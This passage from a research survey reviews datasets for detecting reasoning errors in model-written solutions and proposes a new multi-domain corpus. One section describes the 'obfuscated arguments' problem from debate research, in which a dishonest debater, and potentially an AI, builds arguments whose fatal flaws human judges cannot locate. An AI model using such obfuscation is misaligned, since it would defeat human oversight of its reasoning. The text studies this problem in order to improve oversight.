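The solutions in MR-Ben usually have five or six steps, except in coding. Reasoning models produce far longer solutions, full of false starts, checks and changes of plan. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built the corpus DeltaBench from 1,236 of these longer solutions, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The corpus has 562 solutions in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 in general reasoning. An automatic check first picked out solutions likely to contain errors.

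A trace averages about 4,400 tokens, too many for annotators to judge line by line, so GPT-4 divided each one into about 16 sections, each covering one subtask. People with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section contained an error and whether it was useful. For a wrong section, they also gave the step where the error began, an explanation and a correction. They judged 27% of the sections redundant. About 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its own work did not lead to the right answer.

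The kinds of errors differed by field. Faulty reasoning accounted for 43% of the errors in general reasoning but 25% in mathematics, where calculation mistakes made up another 15%. In programming, 17% of the errors were in form. In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstanding was most common (20%), followed by wrong knowledge and faulty reasoning (17% each). A checker trained only on mathematical errors would therefore have few examples to learn from for one of the main kinds of error in science.

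On DeltaBench, a critic must find every wrong section of a trace, not just the first. Its F1 is calculated for each trace and then averaged. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8 out of 100. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had led every subject in MR-Ben, did worse than the small GPT-4o-mini. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tasks and solutions differ so much, but they show that a model's rank on short solutions may not hold on long ones.

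The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. This result depends partly on the cutoff He and colleagues used. They counted a section as wrong if the PRM scored it more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, however many are wrong.

Agents make a different kind of error because their steps are actions as well as statements. An agent that emails the wrong person cannot undo it by noticing the mistake later. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of five models working as agents on 200 tasks, which range from answering questions with a search engine to serving customers under a company's rules. In one record, the agent accepts a user's claim without using the tool that could have verified it.

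Annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). Neutral steps are reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. After an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

The team tested this rule for propagated errors by having models label steps and then pick the best of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as the judge, the chosen attempt succeeded 64.2% of the time under the rule, but only 50.9% when the model judged each step independently. Without the reasoning mode, the rule lowered the success rate slightly, from 52.8% to 49.1%. Tracing the consequences of an error seems to help only if the judge can do it reliably.

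Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They had seen suggested labels from three language models, which could have biased them towards the same answers. New annotators labelled 100 of the records without seeing suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. But a modest bias would also produce the five-point drop, so the test does not rule one out.

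The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of the records. The best open model with at most 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. In a detailed analysis of two models' mistakes, both labelled steps correct too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

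The share of correct steps is also a misleading measure of the agents' own ability. The smallest agent, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make more errors.

### What the corpora cover

The table compares these corpora with the main text corpora from earlier sections. "Injected" includes errors that a model drafted and people revised.

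| Corpus | Fields | Size | Source of errors | Label | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | competition mathematics | 75,000 solutions | natural | steps, mostly up to the first error | paid labellers |
| Math-Shepherd | school and competition mathematics | 440,000 solutions | natural | every step | roll-outs |
| ProcessBench | school to olympiad mathematics | 3,400 solutions | natural | first error | people with doctoral-level training |
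| PRMBench | competition mathematics | 6,216 solutions | injected | every step, with error category | GPT-4o, as injector; people checked a tenth |
| Hard2Verify | olympiad mathematics | 200 solutions | natural | every step | people, most with advanced degrees |
| Open Proof Corpus | school and undergraduate contests | 5,062 proofs | natural | pass or fail, with reasons | former olympiad contestants |
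| MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train | 14 college subjects | 84,098 solutions | natural | steps up to the first error | judge model |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | physics | 237 solutions | natural | verdict and location | physicists and language models |
| *Beyond Imitation* | machine-learning papers | 1,164 contradictions | injected | location | models, as injectors |
| MR-Ben | mathematics, three sciences, medicine, logic, code | 5,975 solutions | natural | first error, reason, correction | graduates |
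| DeltaBench | mathematics, code, three sciences, general reasoning | 1,236 traces | natural | every section, with explanation | people with higher degrees |
| AgentProcessBench | tool use | 1,000 records | natural | every step | computer science graduates |
| Adversarial MedQA | medicine | 319 answers | natural | verdict and explanation | clinicians |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | biology, chemistry, physics | 396 solutions | injected | first error | scientists |
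| Modified TheoremQA | mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | 190 solutions | injected | first error, with explanation | GPT-4 and the researchers |
| Python650 | code | 648 programs, 1,296 reviews | injected bugs, model-written reviews | verdict and explanation | programmers |
| CELS | law, surgery, Lojban | 452 arguments, 4,843 sentences | natural, half on an assigned wrong side | every sentence, with explanation | lawyers, clinicians, Lojban speakers |

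The three largest corpora have either mathematical content or labels from a model. Human labels outside mathematics number in the thousands at most, and some fields are barely represented. Law, for example, has 40 arguments about ten questions, all from two branches of American law. Both medical datasets rely on exam or textbook questions, which give the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, unlike a real patient's notes. The errors in the scientific papers are contradictions inserted on purpose rather than mistakes scientists made.

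None of the corpora with human labels treats economics, philosophy, history or public policy as a field. MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train includes exam questions on the first three, but a judge model labelled the solutions. The questions are also multiple-choice, with a single accepted answer, whereas historians and economists spend much of their time on questions without one. Modified TheoremQA has finance problems, which are close to economics, but they are calculations.

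The gaps follow from how researchers build these corpora. Nearly all of them start with an answer key, a reference solution, a set of test cases or a sound original, which separates right from wrong before any expert reads the reasoning. Even the lawyers in CELS reviewed arguments about questions from a bar exam guide that already indicated which of the two answers was better. An argument about whether to raise the minimum wage has no such starting point, so annotators would have to judge its steps without first knowing whether its conclusion is right.

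## Marking errors in arguments that no proof can settle

Here is an invented argument against raising the minimum wage:

1. When the price of something rises, buyers usually buy less of it.
2. A higher minimum wage raises the price of low-paid labour.
3. So employers will hire fewer low-paid workers.
4. Workers who lose their jobs are worse off.
5. So a higher minimum wage harms low-paid workers.
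6. The government should not raise the minimum wage.

One careful reader marks step 3 because the rule in step 1 has exceptions. An employer with enough power to hold wages down may be able to pay more without cutting jobs. Another accepts step 3 as a fair rule of thumb but marks step 5, because most workers may keep their jobs and earn more, and the argument has no step comparing their gain with the others' loss.

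A first-error label would be "3" for one reader and "5" for the other. It would not show whether the first reader also objects to step 5. Suppose a third reader objected only to step 6, which moves from a harm to a policy without considering any benefits. The three labels would then all differ, and ProcessBench would discard the argument unless two more annotators both chose the same one of those labels.

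The readers disagree partly because the argument leaves premises out. Step 5 needs the unstated premise that the losses outweigh the gains. Such gaps are normal. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite 3,175 arguments as lists of premises and a conclusion. The arguments came from debating handbooks, a newspaper column, other collections and language models. GPT-5.2 judged that, on average, about 41% of the premises in the rewritten versions were only implicit in the originals. An annotator who marked every unstated premise as an error would therefore reject nearly all ordinary arguments, but one who ignored them all would miss the problem in step 5.

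Step 3 is also more likely to be true of a large rise than a small one, so two readers can agree about the economics and still disagree about whether the step is good enough.

Step 5 is also vague. It follows from steps 3 and 4 if "harms low-paid workers" means that some of them lose out, but not if it means that they lose out on the whole.

A vague statement can look wrong even when it is sound. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about Marla, who is taking a two-year course in Denver and has no definite plans to leave. Under the legal test, she is domiciled there if she intends to stay "indefinitely", which includes having open-ended plans. A model described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous" and then correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado. GPT-4o, acting as the checker, marked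 the remark about ambiguity as a misinterpretation, although Mishra and colleagues themselves call her plans ambiguous. The remark is true in the everyday sense and wrong only as a statement about the legal test.

### Errors that no single step contains

An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose someone adds to the wage argument that restaurant employment fell by 2% in the year after a city raised its minimum wage. The figure may be correct, but it gives the wrong impression if employment fell by 3% in nearby cities that didn't raise theirs. The argument omits this comparison, so an annotator has no false step to mark, and one who knows nothing about the nearby cities won't notice the omission.

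Annotators find it hard to agree on omissions even when they are looking for them. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed least on cherry picking (0.34) and vagueness (0.37), compared with 0.71 for both slogans and attempts to cast doubt on someone.

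The instructions for a checker can also exclude such errors. *LexReward* (2026), a system for scoring legal reasoning, prompts its reviewer to check whether an essential step is missing but to report "only defects that can be clearly located". A reviewer can locate a gap between two steps, but a fact missing from the argument as a whole has no obvious location.

Errors can also build up from slips that are too small to mark. *Should we just be building more datasets?* mentions chains from WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". Here is an invented chain:

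1. A chairlift seat is a kind of chair.
2. A chair is a kind of furniture.
3. Furniture is a kind of household item.
4. So a chairlift seat is a household item.

Each of the first three steps sounds acceptable because it is true of typical cases, but the conclusion requires all three to hold without exception. One annotator might mark step 2 as the error, since not every chair is furniture, and another might mark step 3, since offices have furniture too.

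Suppose each step of a longer argument has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier steps are. The chance that all seven steps of such an argument are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A process reward model that scored each step at 0.9 would flag none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to compare solutions, would give 0.48 and show that the argument as a whole is doubtful. But the product could still miss the error in the chairlift chain. Step 2 might score 0.99 because nearly all chairs are furniture, even though chairlift seats are among the exceptions.

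A checker can sometimes tell that an argument contains a mistake without finding where it is. In Recchia's example, the checker puts the solution of an equation back into the original equation, and if the two sides differ, there is a mistake somewhere. For the chairlift chain, comparing the conclusion with common knowledge is enough. The wage argument has no such quick test. Even when a quick test exists, a first-error label can't record its result, because the label requires a step number for every flawed solution.

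### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes an expert knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They ran debates in which two people argued before a human judge, one for the right answer to a physics question and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

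They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has published them. In a slightly simplified version of the example, a dishonest debater argues that there are no such factors. At least one would have to be below the number's square root, so the debater splits the candidates below it into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but finding out which would be a step towards factoring the number. If the judge asks for more detail about one range, the dishonest debater splits it again, and almost every small range the judge could examine contains no factor.

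Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

In one method, a debater starts with a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim implies the answer, then repeats this with further claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that at least one of five is false is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Even the argument's writer may not know which claims are false.

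Honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out an honest argument for comparison, it had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. Experts may have good reasons to trust an answer, but these often depend on concepts and experience that are hard to break into steps for a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar problem with AI systems, where reasoning short enough for an AI to judge may become far too long when written out in a form that people can judge.

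An expert annotating an obfuscated argument could label it as flawed but would have to leave the error's location blank. Datasets that require a location exclude these cases, so a high score on one of them is not evidence that a checker can handle obfuscated arguments.

### Collections of named fallacies

The largest collections of errors in everyday argument cover fallacies, which are recognised patterns of bad reasoning such as attacking a person instead of their claim. LOGIC, from 2022, has 2,449 labelled examples of 13 fallacies, collected from online quizzes. Its companion, LogicClimate, has 1,079 from news articles about climate change.

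Annotators often disagree about which fallacy a text contains. For example, someone might argue that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) write in *MAFALDA* that this could be false causality, because the first win does not cause the second, or causal oversimplification, because the first win helps but other factors matter too. They relabelled 200 texts from earlier collections, and their labels were similar to the original ones for 71.5% of the texts. Part of the difference arose because they used a different list of fallacies.

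These texts are hard for people as well as models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from Helwe and colleagues' tests. The people labelled only 20 of the texts.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-3.5, the best of 13 models | Average of four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fallacy? | 0.435 | 0.627 | 0.749 |
| Which of three broad kinds? | 0.061 | 0.201 | 0.352 |
| Which exact fallacy? | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

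When Helwe and colleagues used one person's labels as the correct answers for the others, the average score for identifying the exact fallacy was at most 0.144. The low scores are therefore partly due to people disagreeing about the labels.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer methods do better. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, added counterarguments, explanations and the writer's likely goals to the prompt, which raised F1 by up to 0.60 over earlier methods without further training. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, improved classification by having models extract typical patterns from examples of each fallacy, though they say subtle cases are still difficult.

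A model that can name a fallacy may still be persuaded by one. Shen, Yuan and colleagues tested this in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), using 19,492 arguments for false answers to factual questions. They kept only cases in which the model first answered correctly and did not accept the false claim when it came without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided the wrong answer in 71% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 90%. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 77% across all sets but only 29% against equivocation, where a word changes its meaning partway through. The arguments also included invented facts, so some failures may come from trusting false information rather than being persuaded by bad logic.

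Finding a flaw in a long argument differs from naming a fallacy in a short text, where the fallacy is usually within a sentence or two and the checker can choose from a list. In a long argument, a word might change its meaning between steps 2 and 19, and a checker that reads each step separately would miss the change. Many flaws also have no standard name. The objection to step 5 of the wage argument resembles hasty generalisation, but the objection to step 3 is about how labour markets work.

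A fallacy label also doesn't show whether the flaw matters. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this would include nearly every argument from evidence, because evidence usually makes a conclusion likely rather than certain. A model can also pick the right label for the wrong reason. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a test of fallacy detection, acknowledges that a correct label does not prove understanding, and that a model would have to explain why the sentence is fallacious to do so.

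### Rating critiques instead of marking steps

Another approach is to show experts a possible objection and ask how good it is. Older collections rate the arguments themselves rather than objections to them. IBM's, created around 2020 for its debating system, contain arguments of one or two sentences, each with a single quality rating from crowd workers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of 442 longer texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether its claims are correct, how central its target is to the original argument, and how successfully it attacks that target.

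One of the texts is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this an overall score of 0 to 0.05, since the premise only describes what someone believes. Another critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to. The same raters gave it 0.95 to 1. Experts can therefore agree about where a philosophical argument fails, at least when they have specific objections to compare. Claude Opus 4 disagreed with the raters on the first critique and gave it 0.9.

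Raters can agree on a critique's overall score while disagreeing about the details. Four raters scored one critique of an argument for approval voting between 0.55 and 0.94 for strength, but between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. Those who found it stronger did not always find it more central. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare models with people on strength multiplied by centrality, rather than on each separately.

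In a test on 52 critiques, most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less after several hours of discussion. The most common causes were different interpretations of the text and different views of how much detail a critique needs. Three large disagreements remained, one about interpretation, one about how convincing an intuition was, and one about whether the original text had already allowed for the objection.

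The best model tested, GPT-5, was not far behind the experts. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on a weighted scale where 0 means identical ratings, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Extra reasoning before the answer helped some models slightly and made others slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to philosophical questions.

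A model could also score well on the dataset by picking up on differences in style, without following the arguments. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the team are almost always strong.

### Step labels in law, but not in philosophy

Cooper and colleagues rate whole critiques, so their dataset does not show which steps of an argument are wrong. No published dataset seems to do that for arguments in philosophy, economics or moral reasoning, though a small or little-known one may exist.

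In law, Mishra and colleagues had four students label the steps of 120 model-written solutions to multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. About a quarter of the roughly 537 steps contained an error, nearly always a misinterpretation of the rules or the situation. The students' agreement on ten of the solutions was 0.82, compared with 0.52 among the lawyers in FindTheFlaws. The students may have agreed more because they had an expert's explanation for every question and because the ten solutions came from a small model, whose mistakes may have been easy to see.

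Other legal datasets are larger but label something else, or use models as labellers. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) has 59,771 step labels for 1,389 legal decisions, but the labels describe the reasoning and do not mark errors. In *LegalReasoner* (2025), models label the steps, and the best model labelled 85.7% of the steps correctly in a hand-labelled sample of 160. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) covers 480 model outputs about Vietnamese law. Law students sorted the errors in these outputs into nine types, with an agreement of 0.72, but labelled each output as a whole.

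### Labels that allow for disagreement

The wage argument could be labelled with more than one acceptable answer. In MAFALDA, each marked passage has a set of acceptable labels, and a checker needs to give only one of them. The same rule for steps would give full credit for either step 3 or step 5. But it would also make guessing easier. With six steps and the option of "no error", a blind guess would be right two times in seven instead of one in seven.

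Ramponi and colleagues keep each annotator's labels separate. They score a model against one annotator at a time and average the results, so a checker that named only step 3 would get half credit. This preserves disagreement between readers, but where the two annotators disagree, even the best single answer scores 50%. The annotators discussed their labels over five rounds and corrected only clear mistakes, so that these would not be counted as disagreement. The work took about 380 hours for 1,440 short posts.

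A written scoring guide, or rubric, can settle some differences in advance, such as how much detail a critique needs, but it is slow to apply. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short text and critique, and their rubric could not remove differences in intuition.

Annotators can also write down the missing premise. For step 5, it might be "the losses of workers who lose their jobs outweigh the gains of those who keep them". Both readers could agree that the argument needs this premise but disagree about whether it is true, and an economist could look for evidence. Of the options here, this one most clearly records what the dispute is about.

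But the premise has to be specific. Ryu and colleagues point out that any argument becomes logically valid if you add "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." A program would then accept the wage argument, but the readers would still disagree about the added premise. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) instead lists the questions that a critical reader should ask about 220 passages from real debates and online discussions.

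Another test is whether the conclusion still has support without the disputed step. In the wage argument, nothing supports step 5 without step 3, so an error in step 3 is serious. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) similarly classes an answer as unsupported if its main conclusion lacks support, but as partially supported if the problem is only in a secondary claim.

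Annotators can check for a misleading omission by adding the missing fact and asking whether the conclusion still holds. Removing steps does not reveal such omissions, because a misleading argument may contain only true statements. The claim about restaurant jobs looks much weaker once annotators add the 3% fall in nearby cities, but only those who know about that fall can do so.

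## Building a multi-domain corpus at several levels of difficulty

Suppose a critic catches 65% of the flawed solutions in algebra but only 55% in contract law. Its skill may not carry over to law, but the legal problems may also have been harder, the solutions longer or the errors better hidden. Researchers can't fully separate these explanations using existing corpora, because the fields they cover differ in several of these ways at once.

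The corpus proposed here is meant to separate them. Nobody has built it, and its composition, examples, sample sizes and budget are new. The findings and methods credited to named researchers come from published work.

### What makes an error hard to find

"Difficult" can mean at least five things:

| What makes the item hard | How to measure it | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard to solve | success rate of a fixed panel of models | choose harder problems, but keep the authors, length and kinds of error the same |
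| The error is subtle | share of weak checkers that miss it | write an obvious and a subtle version of the same mistake |
| The solution is long | number of steps | add sound, relevant steps around the same error |
| Checking takes rare knowledge | expert minutes, and the rise in detection once the checker has the relevant fact | state the fact in the problem or leave it out |
| A strong model wrote the solution | the author's success rate on a common set of problems | have weak and strong models solve the same problems |

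Hard problems do not necessarily produce errors that are hard to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. They measured each problem's difficulty by letting every model try it 64 times and averaging the success rates. On harder problems, the judges rejected a larger share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of their mistaken rejections on hard problems, they had made an error in their own solution.

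The strength of the model that wrote a solution had a much larger effect on whether judges caught its errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solution-writing model had got wrong at least once, so differences between problems probably don't explain the gap. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and build on it consistently. Pandit and colleagues also found that weaker models' errors were easier to catch. In their Hard2Verify dataset, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all had the least trouble with errors by Claude, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions.

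Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Their results therefore don't cover faulty reasoning behind correct answers, or show whether the judge found the step with the error.

A writer can vary subtlety alone by changing how visible a mistake is. In the jacket solution, someone who misuses the 20 percent discount could conclude that the full price was 64 dollars, which is obviously wrong because it is below the sale price. An answer of 96 dollars comes from a similar mistake but looks plausible. The share of weak checkers that miss an error depends on which checkers are on the panel, so it is better to record this share than to select items by it. It is also better to leave those checkers out of the later tests.

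The kind of error also affects how hard it is to find. In *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning with images, several systems caught nearly all the wrong or repeated steps. But every system caught fewer than about a third of the unnecessary steps, and most caught almost none of the swapped steps. If an algebra set contained mostly wrong calculations and a legal set mostly omissions, algebra would seem easier even if the critic were equally skilled in both fields.

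The time experts spend on an item is only a rough guide to how much knowledge it requires, because they also spend time following the argument. In Adversarial MedQA, for example, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but that figure does not show how long they spent looking things up. Giving the checker the missing fact tests the need for knowledge more directly.

Experts' ratings often combine several kinds of difficulty. In *MedErrBench* (2026), a multilingual dataset of medical errors, annotators rated items as easy, medium or hard based on how clear the clinical clues were, how rare the condition was, how many reasoning steps were needed, and how long and ambiguous the text was. If a critic does badly on the hard items, we can't tell from the rating alone which of these factors is responsible.

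Difficulty is also hard to compare across fields. *SPARK* (2026) describes 4,500 program-generated problems in three fields, with difficulty set by features such as the length of a chain of rules or the size of a graph. Its difficulty scale runs from 0 to 1 within each field, but a logic problem at 0.5 need not be as hard as a graph problem at 0.5. The success rate of a panel of models is easier to compare across fields if it is corrected for guessing. On questions with four options, a success rate of 50% suggests that the models found the answer without guessing only about a third of the time, since (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

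### The same error in three fields

*Matched items* put the same kind of error into different fields. In these three invented examples, the solution applies a rule without meeting its condition:

- **Algebra.** The problem asks for every *x* with *x*² − 2*x* = 3*x* − 6. The solution rewrites this as *x*(*x* − 2) = 3(*x* − 2), divides both sides by *x* − 2 and concludes that *x* = 3. Dividing is valid only if *x* − 2 is not zero, and *x* = 2 is also an answer.
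- **Pharmacology.** A patient takes 300 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin a day. The solution concludes that doubling the dose will double the steady level in the blood. This is valid only if the body removes the drug in proportion to its level. At ordinary doses the body is already removing phenytoin at close to its maximum rate, so the level could much more than double.
- **Contract law.** A seller offers a car by letter and states that an acceptance counts only once it arrives. The buyer posts an acceptance on Monday, and the seller withdraws the offer by phone on Tuesday. The solution concludes that they had a contract on Monday, because an acceptance takes effect on posting. That rule applies only if the offer does not say otherwise.

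Each flawed item is paired with a sound one that has the same solution but one different fact in the problem. In the sound versions, the algebra problem asks only for values of *x* greater than 2; the patient takes lithium, whose level does rise in proportion to the dose; and the seller's letter does not mention when an acceptance counts. A checker that judged these solutions by their style, or without reading the problem, could do no better than chance.

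The legal problem includes the crucial term of the offer, but the pharmacology problem requires a fact about phenytoin that it doesn't give. A second version could add that the body is already removing the drug almost as fast as it can. If a critic caught the error only in that version, it probably lacked the knowledge rather than the ability to check a rule's condition.

Pandit and colleagues' annotation guidelines already cover this kind of error in mathematics. For every theorem a solution used, annotators had to check that the theorem's assumptions held and that the solution described and applied its consequence correctly. The same instruction would work for a legal rule or a dosing rule. Other errors that occur in every field include leaving out a case and using one word in two senses.

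Errors of the same kind can still differ in difficulty, so the builders would need to measure each item in the ways described above. Matched errors would make up only a third of the corpus because they are injected, and scores on injected errors may not predict how a critic handles natural ones.

### From problems to labelled solutions

The corpus would cover algebra, physics, pharmacology, contract law and economics. All the problems would have accepted answers, which are needed to calculate the panel's success rate. Open questions in policy and philosophy would go into a separate, smaller set whose labels allow for disagreement.

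Each field would have three levels of difficulty, based on ranges of solver success that Zhou and colleagues examined: 80 to 90% for easy problems, 40 to 50% for medium ones and 10 to 30% for hard ones. In their tests, judges' accuracy in assessing solutions to medium problems rose steadily with their ability to solve problems themselves. On hard problems, their accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two areas. A corpus of only hard problems would therefore do little to distinguish good judges from mediocre ones.

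Each combination of field and level would have 375 flawed and 375 sound solutions. Each set of 375 would include 125 solutions from weak models, 125 from strong models and 125 from the matched items. Over the three levels, each field would then have 375 flawed solutions from each source. This design would allow comparisons between weak and strong models and between levels.

Collecting strong models' errors on easy problems would take many attempts. If a model gives the right answer 99% of the time, collecting 125 wrong answers would take about 12,500 attempts. A program could find the wrong answers using an answer key, but experts would also have to read some solutions with right answers. Otherwise, the corpus would contain no natural examples of faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer.

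Next, the builders would divide every solution into steps of similar size. Wang and colleagues note that most researchers split at blank lines, which can cut a derivation or a piece of code in half. They also warn that a language model may divide the same text differently each time, or change its wording. Sun and colleagues still used a model to divide the solutions in LSR-Ben, and found changes in fewer than 1% of them. A program could catch such changes by removing the line breaks from the original and divided versions and comparing the two.

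Sun and colleagues also offer a good procedure for settling disagreements. Three annotators independently marked the first error in each solution and explained why it was an error, and they could skip any solution they lacked the knowledge to judge. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or argue against them. If they still disagreed, they read the replies and decided whether to change their minds. If no two annotators agreed after that, the team dropped the solution. Together with another filter, this removed about 15% of the solutions, compared with about 30% in ProcessBench. The proposed corpus would keep disputed solutions in a separate set, because they may include cases where the definition of an error fails.

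LSR-Ben excludes solutions with a wrong final answer but no marked error, so all its sound solutions have right answers. This is reasonable, but it lets checkers judge a solution by its final answer alone. The proposed corpus would therefore have separate scores for flawed solutions with right answers.

Before releasing the corpus, the builders would test for other shortcuts. They could train a simple program to use length, formatting and vocabulary to guess which solutions are flawed, and ask a model to judge solutions without showing it the problems. On the 750 solutions in a cell, random guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases. If the program scored 60%, it would be relying on a clue unrelated to the reasoning, and the builders would need to rebalance the cell.

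Finally, the builders would keep a randomly chosen third of the corpus secret. If a critic did clearly better on the public part, the public items had probably leaked into its training data. With 3,750 public and 1,875 secret flawed solutions, this comparison could detect a difference of about four points. Testing a commercial model would still mean sending it the secret items, so the builders would need the company's agreement not to store or train on them.

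### How many solutions each cell needs

The figure of 375 comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the critic's true detection rates in two cells, and *n* is the number of flawed solutions needed in each. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 65% and 55%, the formula gives

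*n* = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.01 = 372

A slightly more careful calculation gives 376, so 375 flawed solutions per cell is a reasonable target. With 200, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. The corpus needs a similar number of sound solutions per cell, because false alarms may also differ between fields.

Comparing two critics takes fewer items, because both can judge the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question, which removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. If one critic is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the items, about 190 flawed solutions are enough to detect a 10-point gap between them.

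Testing whether training in one field transfers to another requires comparing the gains in both. Suppose training on algebra improves a critic by 15 points in algebra and 5 points in contract law. Each gain is measured by having the critic judge the same items before and after training, but the difference between the gains includes the random error of both. If training changes whether the critic is right on a quarter of the items in each field, detecting this 10-point difference again takes about 375 flawed solutions per field.

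These calculations treat the items as independent, but they may not be, because a critic that misunderstands a problem may misjudge every solution to it. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. Here, if 375 solutions came from 125 problems, three for each, and results for the same problem had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 234 independent solutions. Using more problems would help, but a fair comparison requires weak and strong authors to solve the same problems, so each cell will have somewhat less power than the formula suggests.

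A further problem is that comparing every pair of the five fields at each level takes 30 tests. With a 5% risk of a false positive in each, one or two would be expected to show a difference even if none existed. Dividing the 5% risk among all 30 tests would double the requirement to about 750 flawed solutions per cell. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance would require fewer solutions.

Even very large tests can leave small differences between models' scores uncertain. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free program for calculating this uncertainty, to reanalyse nine models' scores on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models with neighbouring scores were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and question-by-question results might have settled some of these cases. *Statistical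 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to compare more than two models together while allowing for related questions.

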